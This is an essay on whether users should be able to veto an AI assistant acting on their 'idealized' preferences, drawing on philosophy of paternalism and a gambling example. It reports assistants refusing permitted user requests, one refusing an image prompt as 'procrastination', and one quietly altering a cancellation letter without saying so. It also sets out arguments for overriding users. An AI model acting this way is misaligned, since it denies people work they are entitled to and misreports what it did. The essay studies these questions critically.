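# Should people be able to veto how an AI idealizes their preferences?

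## What it means for an AI to idealize someone's preferences

An AI assistant that acts for someone needs some account of what that person wants. The simplest account is the person's expressed preference, which is whatever they say or choose now. The assistant can also act on an idealized preference, which is what the person would want under better conditions, such as more information, more time or less temptation. Idealization means using the idealized preference to correct or replace the expressed one. Philosophers and doctors argued about versions of this long before software could do it, and much of the argument is about whether the actual person may stop it.

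Suppose Dana tells her assistant in January to help her stop betting online, and it closes her betting account. In June she asks it to reopen the account. The assistant infers from her history that she would rather keep it closed if she thought it over. It could reopen the account, talk to her first, stall, or refuse.

Each of these has drawbacks. *Adaptive Capitulation (2026)*, a paper on how chatbots respond to vulnerable users, says that complying may enable harm, while overriding what the user says she intends undermines her autonomy and erodes trust. Too much restriction also pushes people toward workarounds, and Dana can open an account with another bookmaker in a few minutes.

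Assistants already do something close to this. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six widely used models spend ten rounds of dialogue with a simulated executive who had removed an employee. The executive then changed course and asked for an email or announcement that went against the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no history, they complied all 130 times, so the resistance came from the history. The models may have been estimating what the executive would want on reflection, or they may just have been sticking to a position they had helped to build.

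An AI might go beyond a person's request because requests and choices are poor evidence of what is good for people, or even of what they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible things to align an AI with. A system infers revealed preferences from choices such as clicks, which can come from ignorance or habit. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* chapter defines idealized preferences as those a person would hold with perfect information and judgment. Most of what an assistant might do for Dana falls well short of that standard.

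### Fred and the two boxes

The standard toy example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A.

We can explain what would be wrong with handing Fred box A in several ways. He would be disappointed, and he would later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B had he known one fact. The example is so persuasive because all these explanations support giving him box B. In Dana's case, they can conflict. She might enjoy an evening's betting and regret it in August, or she might never regret it but still have decided otherwise had someone shown her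 her total losses for the year.

Yudkowsky also lists what the helper might do. The helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. He could hand over box B, or destroy box A with a flamethrower. He could quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make the mistake and learn from it. These options all rest on the same estimate of what Fred wants, but they give him different amounts of say. Advice leaves him free to insist on box A. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, but never learns that the helper did something he might have refused.

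The boxes are an easy case because knowing where the diamond is would change Fred very little. In Yudkowsky's hard case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognize the person he would become.

Extrapolation distance measures how hard it would be to explain an idealized preference to the person as she is now. Yudkowsky also includes how firm the steps leading to that preference are. The starting point is her actual decision. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, she would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious in hindsight. At long distance, her present self would find the preference incomprehensible, which is different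 from finding it annoying or outrageous.

Suppose Dana has forgotten that her rent is due tomorrow and would drop her request if reminded. Her idealized preferences are then a short distance from her current ones. The distance is medium if she would drop the request only after months of talking about what betting does for her. It is long if the idealized Dana has given up on money altogether, for reasons the present Dana cannot follow.

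Only the short distance allows a quick check, which is to explain the idealized preference to Dana and listen to her answer. Her actual agreement after hearing the explanation is endorsement. Hypothetical consent, which she would give under stated conditions but has not given, is weaker. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should stay within short distances, though he does not apply the rule unchanged to powerful AIs.

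Besides distance, Yudkowsky describes two other problems. He calls it "spread" when extrapolating a person gives no single predictable answer, and "muddle" when the answers contradict each other, as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Dana may well be muddled in the same way, sorry if the account is open and angry if it stays shut.

### What the assistant corrects, and on what evidence

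The mildest form of idealization corrects a factual mistake, as when Dana thinks she has money left in her account but has none. A stronger form discounts a temptation or bias, such as a wish to bet that she might feel only late at night after a bad day and would disown by morning. Some methods for learning a person's goals from behavior are meant to remove cognitive biases, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats as arguably an attempt to recover informed preferences. But someone still has to decide what counts as a bias, and Dana's pleasure in risk could be either a bias or a taste like any other.

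The most ambitious kind of idealization changes what the person values. Dana knows the odds, is calm, and thinks betting is worth the money, but the assistant follows the preferences of an imagined, wiser Dana who thinks it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry uses the example of a man about to jump out of a window to distinguish mistakes about facts from disagreements about values. Even a cautious paternalist would restrain him if he believed he would float gently down, because he would be wrong about a fact. But if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, the disagreement is about values.

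Real cases blur the distinction between learning a fact and acquiring a value. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. He probably both learned facts and acquired a value. Another person campaigns against green shoes, sincerely believing they do it out of kindness, but lacks a fact about their own mind and would stop if they saw how much bitterness was behind the campaign.

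Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Ben-Moshe argues that idealization is still paternalism even though its standard is supposed to be the person's own, but that this kind of paternalism is easier to justify. His main example is Mr. R., who was paralyzed from the neck down in a riding accident and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can appeal to his "true" self, for which the evidence lies mostly in the past, or to an "ideal" self with more imagination or more coherent values, for which the evidence lies mostly in the future. By contrast, a physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's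 religion is mistaken applies a standard that comes entirely from outside the patient.

Ben-Moshe then asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating, rather than through a nonrational conversion such as a blow to the head. This test resembles extrapolation distance closely but not exactly, because deliberation might take years and still count. Ben-Moshe also accepts that if Mr. R. has talked his situation through over an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

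So it matters whether the assistant's picture of the better-placed Dana comes from her own earlier statement, an inference from data, or a general theory of what is good for people. Medical ethics ranks three similar sources for decisions about patients who can no longer decide for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* entry, the orthodox order begins with the advance directive, the instructions a person gives while competent about their medical care if they lose competence. Without one, a surrogate uses substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided. Only when too little is known of the patient's wishes does the surrogate decide by the patient's best interests. This order is useful for thinking about Dana, with the large reservation that physicians defer to competent patients, and nobody has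 shown that Dana is incompetent.

Dana's January message asked for help to stop betting, but it did not say what the assistant should do if she changed her mind. It therefore falls short of a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, which is an instruction to disregard one's own later refusal in stated circumstances, as Ulysses told his crew to ignore his pleas while he was tied to the mast. Yang reports a clearer case, in which a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Another user asked for one more image prompt after several "final" attempts. The assistant called this procrastination and refused, though the user had set no rule against it.

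An inferred preference is one that a system estimates from data rather than being told. It isn't necessarily idealized. An assistant that notices Dana always picks aisle seats has inferred a preference without improving on it. Problems arise when a system acts on its guesses about people's motives. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers users' motivations from unstructured records of their activity. The paper warns that the system could become paternalistic, and that AI outputs often sound authoritative in a way that hides the subjective judgments in them.

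The data may also reflect the assistant's own influence. Preference shaping is a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, describes conversations in which the AI told people what they "should" do about spending, dating or substance use, and users adopted its language and prescriptions as their own standards. If Dana came to dislike betting because of five months of remarks from her assistant, her history is partly a record of the assistant's advice, so citing that history against her in June is circular.

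### What a veto can stop

A veto here means the actual person's power to stop an idealization from being acted on, without having to persuade the system. In 38 of the 41 runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the executive's text, it asked for an explanation or a rethink first rather than refusing outright. A user who has to give a good enough answer before getting the email can make their case but does not have a veto. Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people and a scripted assistant, which in some versions questioned their decision to cancel an investment. Those participants only had to repeat the instruction to get their letter, so they did have a veto.

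People are also better able to use a veto when they know the AI has changed something. In another version of the experiment, the assistant supplied a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without mentioning the change. Of 60 participants, 45 sent that letter, and 11 of those said afterwards that they still meant to cancel. On average, this group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question them than one that simply complied.

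Vetoes also differ in how much they stop.

| What Dana stops | What she might say | What the assistant may still do |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | "Reopen it anyway." | Keep its view of her and raise it next time |
| An inference about her | "Stop assuming that I regret betting." | Draw other inferences from the same records |
| A method of idealizing | "Don't read my spending for clues about what I want." | Rely on her own earlier instructions |
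| Idealization altogether | "From now on, do what I ask." | Inform and advise her, then do as she asks |

The narrow vetoes are easy to use, but a person may have to use them again every week. The broadest veto settles the matter, but Fred could miss out on the diamond as a result. Although his helper could still tell him where it is, he would get the empty box if he did not listen.

A veto lets the assistant idealize Dana's preferences unless she objects, whereas a requirement of prior consent means it must wait until she agrees. An opt-out is a veto that takes effect only if the person acts against a default, as when an employer enrolls everyone in a pension plan and lets them leave. Automatic enrollment is also a familiar example of a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers choice while leaving every option open.

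Editing a profile is also different. Dana might delete the note that says she is trying to quit, and that could change the assistant's behavior, but Yang argues that users should be able to depart from an inferred earlier self without first correcting the model. Leaving the service is cruder still, because it ends all the assistant's help along with the idealizing, and it becomes less of a choice as the assistant runs more of her life.

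British gambling rules show how a refusal can take effect without anyone judging it. Under the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion* code, which sets out good practice for online operators, the shortest exclusion on offer should last between six and twelve months. If Dana had signed up for one in late January, she could not have come back in early June. Once the chosen period ends, the exclusion stays in place for at least seven more years unless she phones or appears in person to ask to gamble again, and then waits one day. The Commission does not require the operator to assess whether she ought to return. The code holds her to her earlier decision for a time, then lets her veto it after a day's delay.

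These examples concern Dana's preferences about her own life. If she asked the assistant to fund the account from her brother's card, it could refuse for the brother's sake, regardless of what she would want on reflection. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction with the example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that a calmer Fred would repudiate. Yudkowsky thinks killing Steve wouldn't really help Fred, but he would refuse on his own ethics even if it did. So giving Fred a veto over how his preferences are idealized wouldn't oblige anyone to help him kill Steve. Such a veto also doesn't settle whose refusal should count when an AI extrapolates the preferences of humanity as a whole, and that kind of extrapolation was the purpose of Yudkowsky's essay.

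Some people, including Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) in *The alignment problem's problem*, defend idealized preferences as a target for AI. One can agree with them and still want Dana to have a veto. On one view she has no veto, and the assistant should act on what she would want if she were better informed, treating her request in June only as evidence of that. On the opposite view her refusal is final, because the account and the life are hers and she has not consented to anyone improving on her preferences. One compromise lets the assistant steer her, for instance by keeping the account closed unless she confirms, as long as she can always opt out. The other lets it idealize her preferences only as far as she agrees to after hearing the explanation.

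## The case for acting on what people would want if better informed

The argument for denying Dana a veto is that her refusal of a correction can come from the same error as her original request. If she asked for the account in June because of a false belief about her losses, or a craving she would disown by morning, then "reopen it anyway" probably has the same source. An assistant that corrected her requests but treated her refusals as final would act on the original error as soon as she repeated it. On this view, the assistant should act on its best estimate of what she would want without the error, and use everything she says, including her refusals, as evidence for that estimate.

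Defenders of this position need a reason to think that the idealized preference is a better guide to Dana's good than the expressed one. Most find it in full-information theories. As Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, these theories imagine the actual person with better information about the world and about what it would be like to live with each of her options. What she would then prefer determines what is good for her now. Usually only some of those preferences count, because a well-informed person might still want to sacrifice her own good for someone else's. The theories are subjective, in that something is good for Dana because she would want it.

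### Three accounts of a person's good

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at times when they matter, without anyone praising or scolding her. Dana would picture her gambling losses for the year again and again, including on evenings when she felt like betting. Brandt would call her wish to bet irrational if it then faded and rational if it lasted, even if her family thought it foolish.

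In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in what they do, and they may rest on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. He thought this principle was consistent with the distinction, because when we say that a man wants something bad for him, we can only mean that it conflicts with what he wants at some deeper level.

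Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, added another step. He imagined a fully informed and fully rational version of a person, whom philosophers often call an ideal advisor, and asked what this advisor would want the actual person to want. A fully informed Dana might feel no pull toward betting and have no use for a block on her own account. But she would know that the actual Dana does feel the pull, and might want her to have the block. According to Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection of Railton's essays, facts about the actual person's own dispositions determine whether her advisor would want this. So what the advisor would want for Dana depends on Dana rather than on an outsider's tastes, and it needn't be good for anyone else.

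The three accounts can conflict. Suppose Dana, calm and with the figures in front of her, still enjoys small bets. Brandt and Harsanyi would have to count betting as something she rationally wants. Railton's advisor might still want her to avoid it, because she knows that the actual Dana rarely stops at small bets. Of the three theories, Railton's gives an assistant the most support for keeping her betting account closed.

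### Why idealize at all?

If what is good for Dana depends on what she wants, it is not obvious why anyone should look past what she wants now. The philosopher David Enoch raised this question in "Why Idealize?" (2005) with an example about a watch, which Sobel retells. We maintain a watch because the time does not depend on it, and a well-maintained watch tracks the time better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to improve. So someone who wants to improve Dana's preferences seems already to believe in a right answer that her preferences should track, in which case they no longer decide what is good for her.

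Idealization is attractive largely because it is supposed to let the assistant help Dana without imposing anyone else's values on her. But if Enoch is right, "what you would want if you were better informed" may be a roundabout way of describing what the assistant's developer thinks is good for people.

Idealized preferences give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more than that in its favor, since one could construct many theories to fit those verdicts. People already try to imagine an option fully before they judge it, but he doesn't think this supports idealization either, because he thinks they do it to discover a value they believe is already there. He allows that a philosopher might offer idealization as a deliberate revision of confused ordinary ideas about value. Sobel replies that many of its best-known defenders offered it as just such a revision,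 so this concession considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion.

Sobel's own answer is to compare idealization to a careful taste test. To find out which ice cream flavor someone likes best, a tester would cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester could do all this double-blind, with no view about which flavor ought to win. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavor, and she then picks the one she likes best. Sobel argues that idealization does the same for the ways a life might go. If someone would stop wanting a thing once she pictured it accurately, then what she wants now is, in a sense, something she has wrongly imagined. Sobel also denies that informed wants are alien to the people who would have them. Travelers ask locals where to eat, and they would not normally feel threatened by the wants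 they might form on hearing the answer.

This seems a good reply, but it only justifies correcting Dana's picture of what another year of betting would be like. It gives no reason to make her more prudent or less fond of risk. Dana already has part of that picture, because she has spent many evenings betting and knows how they feel, while the assistant has only her records. The assistant knows more about things like totals and trends, but it can simply show her those.

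Enoch responded to the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Zhuang has since argued, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, that Railton's account either lacks normative force or is circular. Dana might raise the first objection by granting that her advisor would want her to stop and asking why she should care. Sobel had earlier doubted that anyone could be fully informed about all her options at once, since a person who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss is like.

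### Four reasons to look past the request

The theories matter in practice only if people's actual choices often differ from what they would want if better informed. The plainest reason to think they do is that choices rest on false beliefs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers B, which would do almost nothing, because he thinks B is the best. Harsanyi concludes that Ron's informed preference is for A. The same reasoning can also add to what a person wants. Sobel points out that someone who has no desire for pineapple, but would love the taste, would still benefit from eating some. So an assistant has reason to suggest things the person hasn't asked for.

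Ron's case is persuasive partly because one sentence from a doctor would probably change his mind. If he still insisted on B after hearing the facts, his preference might rest on distrust of doctors or an aversion to A. We would then have to ask whether that distrust or aversion was another error or part of what he wants.

People also act against their own settled aims. Harsanyi calls drug addiction a good test for his theory. An addict has strong reasons to stop, since the drug may ruin his health, work and family life, but also strong reasons to continue, since he may enjoy it greatly and dread withdrawal. Suppose he decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, but gives in whenever the urge comes. If he seems serious about stopping, for instance because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes stopping to be his real preference. Dana's message in January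 looks like evidence of this kind.

But Harsanyi also holds that if the addict decides, after equally careful thought, that he would be better off continuing, then continuing is his informed preference. Harsanyi expects most patients in severe pain to choose to keep taking addictive painkillers, though he notes that Freud refused them in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. The assistant therefore needs to know which of Dana's messages she had thought through. She may have written the January message in a panic after a heavy loss and the June message after months of thought.

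Harsanyi goes further with preferences he calls spurious, such as a neurotic's wish to wash his hands dozens of times a day, and would not count them as real preferences at all. If Dana's betting is compulsive, the case for ignoring her June request is much stronger. But someone has to diagnose the compulsion, and a person who bets often because she enjoys it can have much the same account history as a person who can't stop.

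Some wants are suspect because of how people came to have them. Jon Elster, in his essay for the Sen and Williams volume, discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what the person can get without her intending it to. If only satisfied wants count, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. In their introduction, Sen and Williams give the more serious example of people under a severely oppressive regime who lack the courage to desire freedom.

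Elster distinguishes adaptation from other ways that wants change. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned something about city life, in which case moving back would not by itself undo the change. If his preference reverses as soon as he returns to the farm, adaptation is the more likely explanation. A Stoic who trains herself to want less also adjusts to what she can have, but she does it on purpose, and Elster thinks her wants can be her own. When other people deliberately produce the want, Elster calls it manipulation.

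When companies build products to hold people's attention, the influence on what people want is closer to manipulation than to sour grapes. Elster doubted that rulers could instill useful desires in their subjects on purpose. A betting company has an easier task, because it can try many versions of a notification and keep whichever brings people back. If Dana wants to bet in June partly because of such notifications, an assistant that defers to her is partly deferring to the bookmaker. How much these products shape anyone's desires is an empirical question, and the general argument doesn't settle it in Dana's case.

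Adaptive preferences are also a problem for an assistant that keeps the account closed. If Dana says after five months that she never much liked betting, she may, like the fox, be dismissing something because she can't have it. Elster offers a partial test: if someone wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, then the want did not come from a lack of alternatives. So Dana's contentment with a closed account is good evidence only if she could reopen it. An assistant that refuses to reopen it would lose some of the best evidence that she prefers it closed. Elster sees a similar risk when couples marry partly to stop themselves from leaving on a whim, since the barrier may change the feelings that led them to create it.

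The remaining reason is that people who ask for help often want the helper to use judgment. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients go to a lawyer or a doctor for superior knowledge and judgment, not just to have their instructions carried out. Even with small requests, someone who asks for the cheapest flight will be unhappy if an assistant books one with a nineteen-hour layover. So it is often a mistake to assume that following a request literally is neutral and that interpreting it is intrusive.

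This works well for requests that leave something open, as "help me stop betting" did. It works less well for "reopen my account", which leaves little to interpret, and hardly at all once the assistant has raised its doubts and Dana has repeated the instruction. The comparison with professionals also supports this limit. A lawyer may think a settlement foolish and argue against it, but the client decides whether to accept. Laukkonen and colleagues, who call the relationship "scaffolded autonomy", themselves say that the client keeps the ultimate choice.

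### An AI that supports flourishing

*Positive Alignment* argues that AI should do more than follow instructions. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. The paper objects that most work on alignment concerns what AI systems should not do. A chatbot can keep every safety rule and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. Training on people's ratings doesn't solve this, because people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

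The paper compares the field to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century concentrated on illness and only later studied what makes lives go well. It calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing, which it takes to include health, meaning, character and close relationships. It also expresses the hope that a system aimed at flourishing would avoid flattery and distraction without a separate rule against each. This is a conjecture, since the paper sets out a research program and reports no trial in which such an assistant left people better off.

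Some of the paper's proposals apply directly to Dana. The paper suggests that memory could help an assistant put long-term projects and reflective values ahead of impulsive requests. It also proposes training models on long interactions so that they can, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. This is more modest than it may sound, because the user has stated the goals herself. A goal that Dana announced in January is a preference she has already expressed. Holding her to it raises other problems, but the assistant would not have to guess what a wiser Dana would want.

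Laukkonen and colleagues concede that a system meant to encourage flourishing can easily overstep if it hides its values, pushes users toward a narrow set of values, and justifies this as kindness. They distinguish guidance that users have authorized to help them act on their own higher-order goals from guidance toward goals that someone else has defined or enforced. They suggest that people who want an assistant that just follows instructions should be able to have one. They accept that individuals routinely misjudge what will make them better off, but they also think that any framework that treats the human good as settled will quickly become oppressive, and that any centralized attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

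They then ask when an AI might acceptably resist what a user says she wants for the sake of flourishing she has not asked for, and they leave the question open. So the paper supports an assistant that notices Dana's long-term goals, reminds her of them and argues with her about them. It does not support the view that she has no veto, which needs a further argument.

### From "better for her" to "over her refusal"

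Suppose the assistant is right that Dana would be better off with the account closed. A full-information theory can explain why that is true, but not what anyone may do about it. Doctors and friends often know what would be better for someone and still have no right to bring it about. A defender of overriding Dana has to show what about her case permits the assistant to act against her wishes, rather than just giving it a good reason to persuade her.

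Even on a purely utilitarian view the step is not automatic, and Harsanyi's essay in the Sen and Williams volume shows why. Harsanyi was worried that utilitarianism would leave nobody free to read a book for fun when they could be helping the poor. He therefore gave some value to free choice itself. Say that one course of action leads to an outcome worth W₁ and another to an outcome worth W₂, where W₁ is larger. Harsanyi adds a procedural utility V, greater than zero, for being free to choose, and permits the second course as long as

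W₂ + V ≥ W₁.

He was writing about how much morality may demand of us, but one can adapt his idea to Dana's case. If a closed account is worth 10 to her, an open one 7, and having her own decision stand 4, then reopening the account is worth 11 in total and keeping it closed is worth 10. The assistant could therefore be entirely right about betting and still harm her by refusing to reopen it.

Harsanyi also thought that we should judge general rules by what would happen if everybody knew them. He gave the example of a rule that let people break promises whenever this did slightly more good, which would leave nobody able to rely on a promise. A rule that let assistants override their users whenever they were confident of doing good would do similar harm. Had Dana known of such a rule, she might never have told her assistant about the betting, and it would have lost the chance to help her in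 January.

The defender can reply that these drawbacks are sometimes small compared with what is at stake. That is plausible if Dana is about to bet her rent money, but much less so if she is betting small sums she can easily spare. Her request doesn't show which is the case, though her bank records might. High stakes also make the assistant's mistakes more serious. If it wrongly takes control of a large part of an adult's money, it seriously wrongs her, even if it was trying to help.

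Irreversibility is mainly a reason to wait. Dana can close a reopened account in a minute, but she can't take back a lost bet, and losing her home could take years to put right. A night's delay keeps both options open and gives her time to calm down, but irreversibility does little to justify continuing to refuse her once she has. Mr. R.'s wish to have his ventilator disconnected is a hard case for anyone who thinks high stakes and irreversibility are enough to justify continued refusal, since even there Ben-Moshe would have the doctors give way after long enough discussion.

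The defender may add that Dana will be grateful later. In June this is only a prediction, and the assistant's own conduct could make it come true. Months of its remarks about betting could persuade her, or she could come to accept that she can't open the account. Even sincere gratitude doesn't show that the assistant had permission. A woman might be glad that a thief took her car the day before its brakes failed, but she still didn't give him the right to take it. Gratitude for similar acts in the past would count for more. If the assistant had stalled Dana before, and she had thanked it the next day and left the account closed when she was free to reopen it, it would have some reason to think she welcomes being stalled.

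The override also has to work, and Dana can go to another bookmaker. To prevent that, the assistant would have to block her payments or watch what she does elsewhere, and each of those steps needs more justification than the last. Showing her the year's losses intrudes much less, so the assistant should at least try that first.

The case for overriding Dana is probably strongest when it is two in the morning, the rent is due tomorrow, she wants to bet it, and she has been glad of a delay before. Keeping her betting account closed until breakfast looks defensible even if she objects. But suppose she looks at the figures at breakfast, takes a few days to think, and still wants the account. Sobel's reason for idealizing was that people should have an accurate picture of what they are choosing, and by then Dana has one. A defender could appeal to Railton's advisor, who might want her kept away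 from betting because she handles it badly. But the assistant can tell Dana that too. If she still disagrees, the assistant would need some reason to trust its view of her weaknesses over her own, and knowing more about betting would not be one.

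## The case for a veto from consent and autonomy

Suppose the assistant did have good reason to trust its own view, for instance because it had watched Dana reopen betting accounts five times and regret it every time. Philosophers who defend a veto on grounds of consent and autonomy think she could still refuse, because the decision is hers even if the assistant is right about betting.

### "Real" selves and hypothetical contracts

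The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known warning against acting for people's "real" selves in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He began with the ordinary idea that a free person is her own master. People notice that they can be slaves to their passions as well as to other people, so they come to think of themselves as divided into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that gives in to impulse. Berlin argued that a ruler who takes the higher self to be the real one can then ignore what people actually want, and bully or torture them on behalf of selves that supposedly want something else.

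Berlin accepted that coercing someone for her own good might sometimes benefit her and was not always wrong. He objected to the claim that nobody is coercing her because she has "really" chosen what the ruler imposes. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if she were different with what she does choose. If the assistant tells Dana that it is keeping the account closed because it thinks betting is bad for her, she knows that it is overruling her and can argue back. If it says it is only doing what she wants, any objection she makes looks like more evidence that she is confused.

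This supports a veto over the assistant's inference about Dana, at least when the assistant treats the inference as her own choice. It gives less support to the claim that she may always stop the action. Berlin was also writing about rulers who had police to enforce their decisions. An assistant that declines to reopen an account does not coerce Dana if she could log in and do it herself, though it comes closer to coercion if it holds her passwords or blocks her payments.

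Ronald Dworkin argued in "The Original Position" that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The essay responds to John Rawls, who had tried to justify principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know what it was worth. If he learns its value on Tuesday, a court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

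A defender of idealization might call the comparison unfair, because the imagined owner knows less than the real one, while the imagined Dana knows more. But Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains the objection in a way that doesn't depend on who knows more. To consent is to use a power, and a power has its effect only when somebody uses it, just as water relieves thirst only if it is actually there. If Dana has never given the assistant control over her betting, it doesn't have that control, even if giving it would have been sensible.

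The objection applies only where consent is needed. An assistant may not need Dana's permission to decline a request, but it needs her permission to block her payments or read her bank records. Suppose she let it read the records so that it could pay her bills. She hasn't agreed to let it search them for clues about what a wiser Dana would want, even if she would have agreed had she understood the benefits. Dworkin's point therefore supports a veto over a method of idealizing, such as inferring what she wants from her spending, as well as over some single actions.

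### Whose decision it is

An assistant could obey Dana every time and still not give her a veto. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, shows how this is possible by comparing two patients who need a feeding tube to survive. Bob has had a stroke, understands the operation, and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl refuses too, but he is confused about where he is, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never been competent to make such decisions. Suppose the surrogate who decides for Carl rules out the operation because Carl so plainly doesn't want it. Then both patients go without the operation because they refused it.

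Carl's refusal counts because of what it implies about his good. Forcing the operation on him might terrify him, or he might be better off for having some control over his life. His surrogate weighs the refusal against everything else, and it happens to outweigh the rest. Groll calls a will like this "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive" because it rules out deciding by what would be good for him, which leaves his doctor nothing to weigh. Groll imagines Bob's doctor telling him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob can fairly object, "It was not your decision to make!", even though he gets what he asked for.

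Now suppose the assistant reopens Dana's account in June after calculating that her anger at a refusal would do her more harm than her likely losses would. She has her account but no veto, because the assistant would have refused if the expected losses had been a little larger. Harsanyi's extra utility for being free to choose has the same weakness. If making the decision herself is worth 4, a benefit of 5 from keeping the account closed outweighs it. On Groll's view, someone who respects a competent person's decision doesn't give it a score.

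His view also limits what Dana can demand. Bob may refuse surgery, but he can't necessarily insist on having it, because his doctor may have reasons against operating that have nothing to do with him. But he can demand that she not turn him down simply for his own good. So the assistant could refuse to use Dana's brother's card, or to break the law, but it couldn't refuse to reopen her account just because betting is bad for her.

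This protects Dana from being overruled for her own good, but it doesn't guarantee her any particular result. Groll describes an employer, Eleanor, who bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her employees' good, though they all oppose it. He thinks she acts wrongly, but that the same ban would be acceptable if she wanted to save money. By the same reasoning, a company that wanted to avoid lawsuits could stop its assistant from handling any gambling account. Dana would be no better off than if the assistant had overruled her for her own good, but she could not complain of paternalism.

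Groll also leaves open the hard question of why it is still wrong to step in when someone is clearly about to choose badly and the person who wants to step in has good grounds for thinking so. He says an answer would need an account of what is valuable about autonomy. He therefore tells us more about what it means to give Dana a veto than about why she should have one.

In her essay on paternalism and contract law (2000), Seana Shiffrin argues that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter within that person's control, because they think their own is better. This requires neither force nor an aim of promoting the other person's welfare. Shiffrin describes such behavior as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency (quoted in Cholbi 2016, *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*). Sheintul (2022), in *On the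 Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, similarly argues that people have a right against others taking over their sphere of legitimate agency.

This view applies even to an assistant that coerces nobody. Cholbi points out that people can act paternalistically by omission, for instance by withholding information from someone for her own benefit. If the assistant keeps finding reasons to put off reopening the account, or leaves betting out of a list of things Dana could do on Saturday, it substitutes its judgment for hers, even though she could do both herself.

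Dana's money and evenings are clearly within her domain. If she may decide what happens there, she may presumably also decide how much help she wants in deciding, so Shiffrin's account supports even the broadest veto, "from now on, do what I ask". It gives weaker support to a veto over what the assistant infers about her. A friend who privately expects Dana to regret betting doesn't intrude on her domain until he acts on that opinion. But an assistant's inferences can affect every suggestion it makes, so they are less private than a friend's thoughts. Dana has a good claim to stop those effects, even if she has no claim to control anyone's opinion of her.

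Cholbi adds that paternalism is a strong objection to an action but not always a decisive one. We have to weigh how much the action benefits the person against how deeply it interferes with her. He distinguishes the powers to recognize that something is worth pursuing, to choose among such things, and to pursue what one has chosen, and he thinks interference is worse when the power is more central to who the person is. If the assistant openly declines to reopen the account, it mostly interferes with Dana's ability to carry out her choice. If it exaggerates her losses to discourage her from betting, it interferes with the choice itself, which is probably worse even though it leaves the account open. A veto that only let her overrule the assistant's actions would therefore miss some of the worst interference.

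### Paternalism by a person's own standards

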